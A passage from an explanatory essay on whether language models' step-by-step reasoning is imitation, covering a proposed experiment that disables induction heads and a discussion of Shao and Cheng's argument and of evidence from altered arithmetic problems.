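A direct test could use a sample with unusual connectives, such as "To begin" and "Hence the tally is", and an unusual layout, such as the result before the calculation ("7 = 12 − 5"). With the sample in the prompt, a researcher would disable token induction heads in one run and function-vector heads in another, then score the connectives, layout, method and validity separately. If disabling the token heads removed "tally" but kept the unusual layout, copying would explain the wording better than the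 layout. The layout might depend on heads like the symbolic induction heads, which continue an arrangement of roles with new items. The researcher could also disable the same heads on problems without a sample to check whether wrong sums came from losing intermediate results.

### Is prompted reasoning only imitation?

Some researchers argue that written reasoning as a whole is imitation. In *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, Shao and Cheng (2025) propose that asking for steps constrains a model to produce text that resembles explanations in its training data. Each step then becomes part of the context for the next, and the answer has the probability

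P(answer | question, instruction, step 1, ..., step k).

On this view, the steps help because such sequences often lead to correct answers in the training data, even if the model doesn't understand why one step follows from another. Shao and Cheng reserve "true reasoning" for a process that, among other things, manipulates abstract symbols whatever their surface form and applies principles to problems with a new structure. They predict that a model would fail at arithmetic in a radically unfamiliar system of symbols because it can only imitate procedures it knows. They argue from theory and report no experiments.

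The main reply to the copying explanation is that a correct answer to a new problem needs a computation that no example contains, so the model can't have copied it from the sample. Llama 3 70B solved 96% of Song and colleagues' altered problems, which had random numbers and meaningless names. PaLM solved more than twice as many problems after examples that used Greek letters instead of numbers as after examples that gave only answers.

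A defender of the imitation view could respond that the models had learned the procedures in training and only filled in new values. The altered problems keep the structure of 12 existing ones, so they can't show that a model would solve problems with a new structure. Still, applying a known procedure to new values is a computation, and doing so with meaningless names meets part of Shao and Cheng's standard for abstract manipulation. If "imitation" includes this, it no longer rules out much of what people ordinarily call reasoning. Experiments would have to settle the remaining disagreement, which is about problems with an unfamiliar structure.

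Where the style comes from is a narrower question than whether the model reasons. Shao and Cheng mostly discuss imitation of training data, not of a sample in the prompt. A model could copy "First" and "So the answer is" from the sample and still compute 25, just as a person can fill in a prescribed form for a calculation and still do the calculation. If changing "First" to "To begin" in the sample made the same change in nearly every reply while the sums stayed correct, the opening words must have come from the sample, whether or not the sums count as reasoning.
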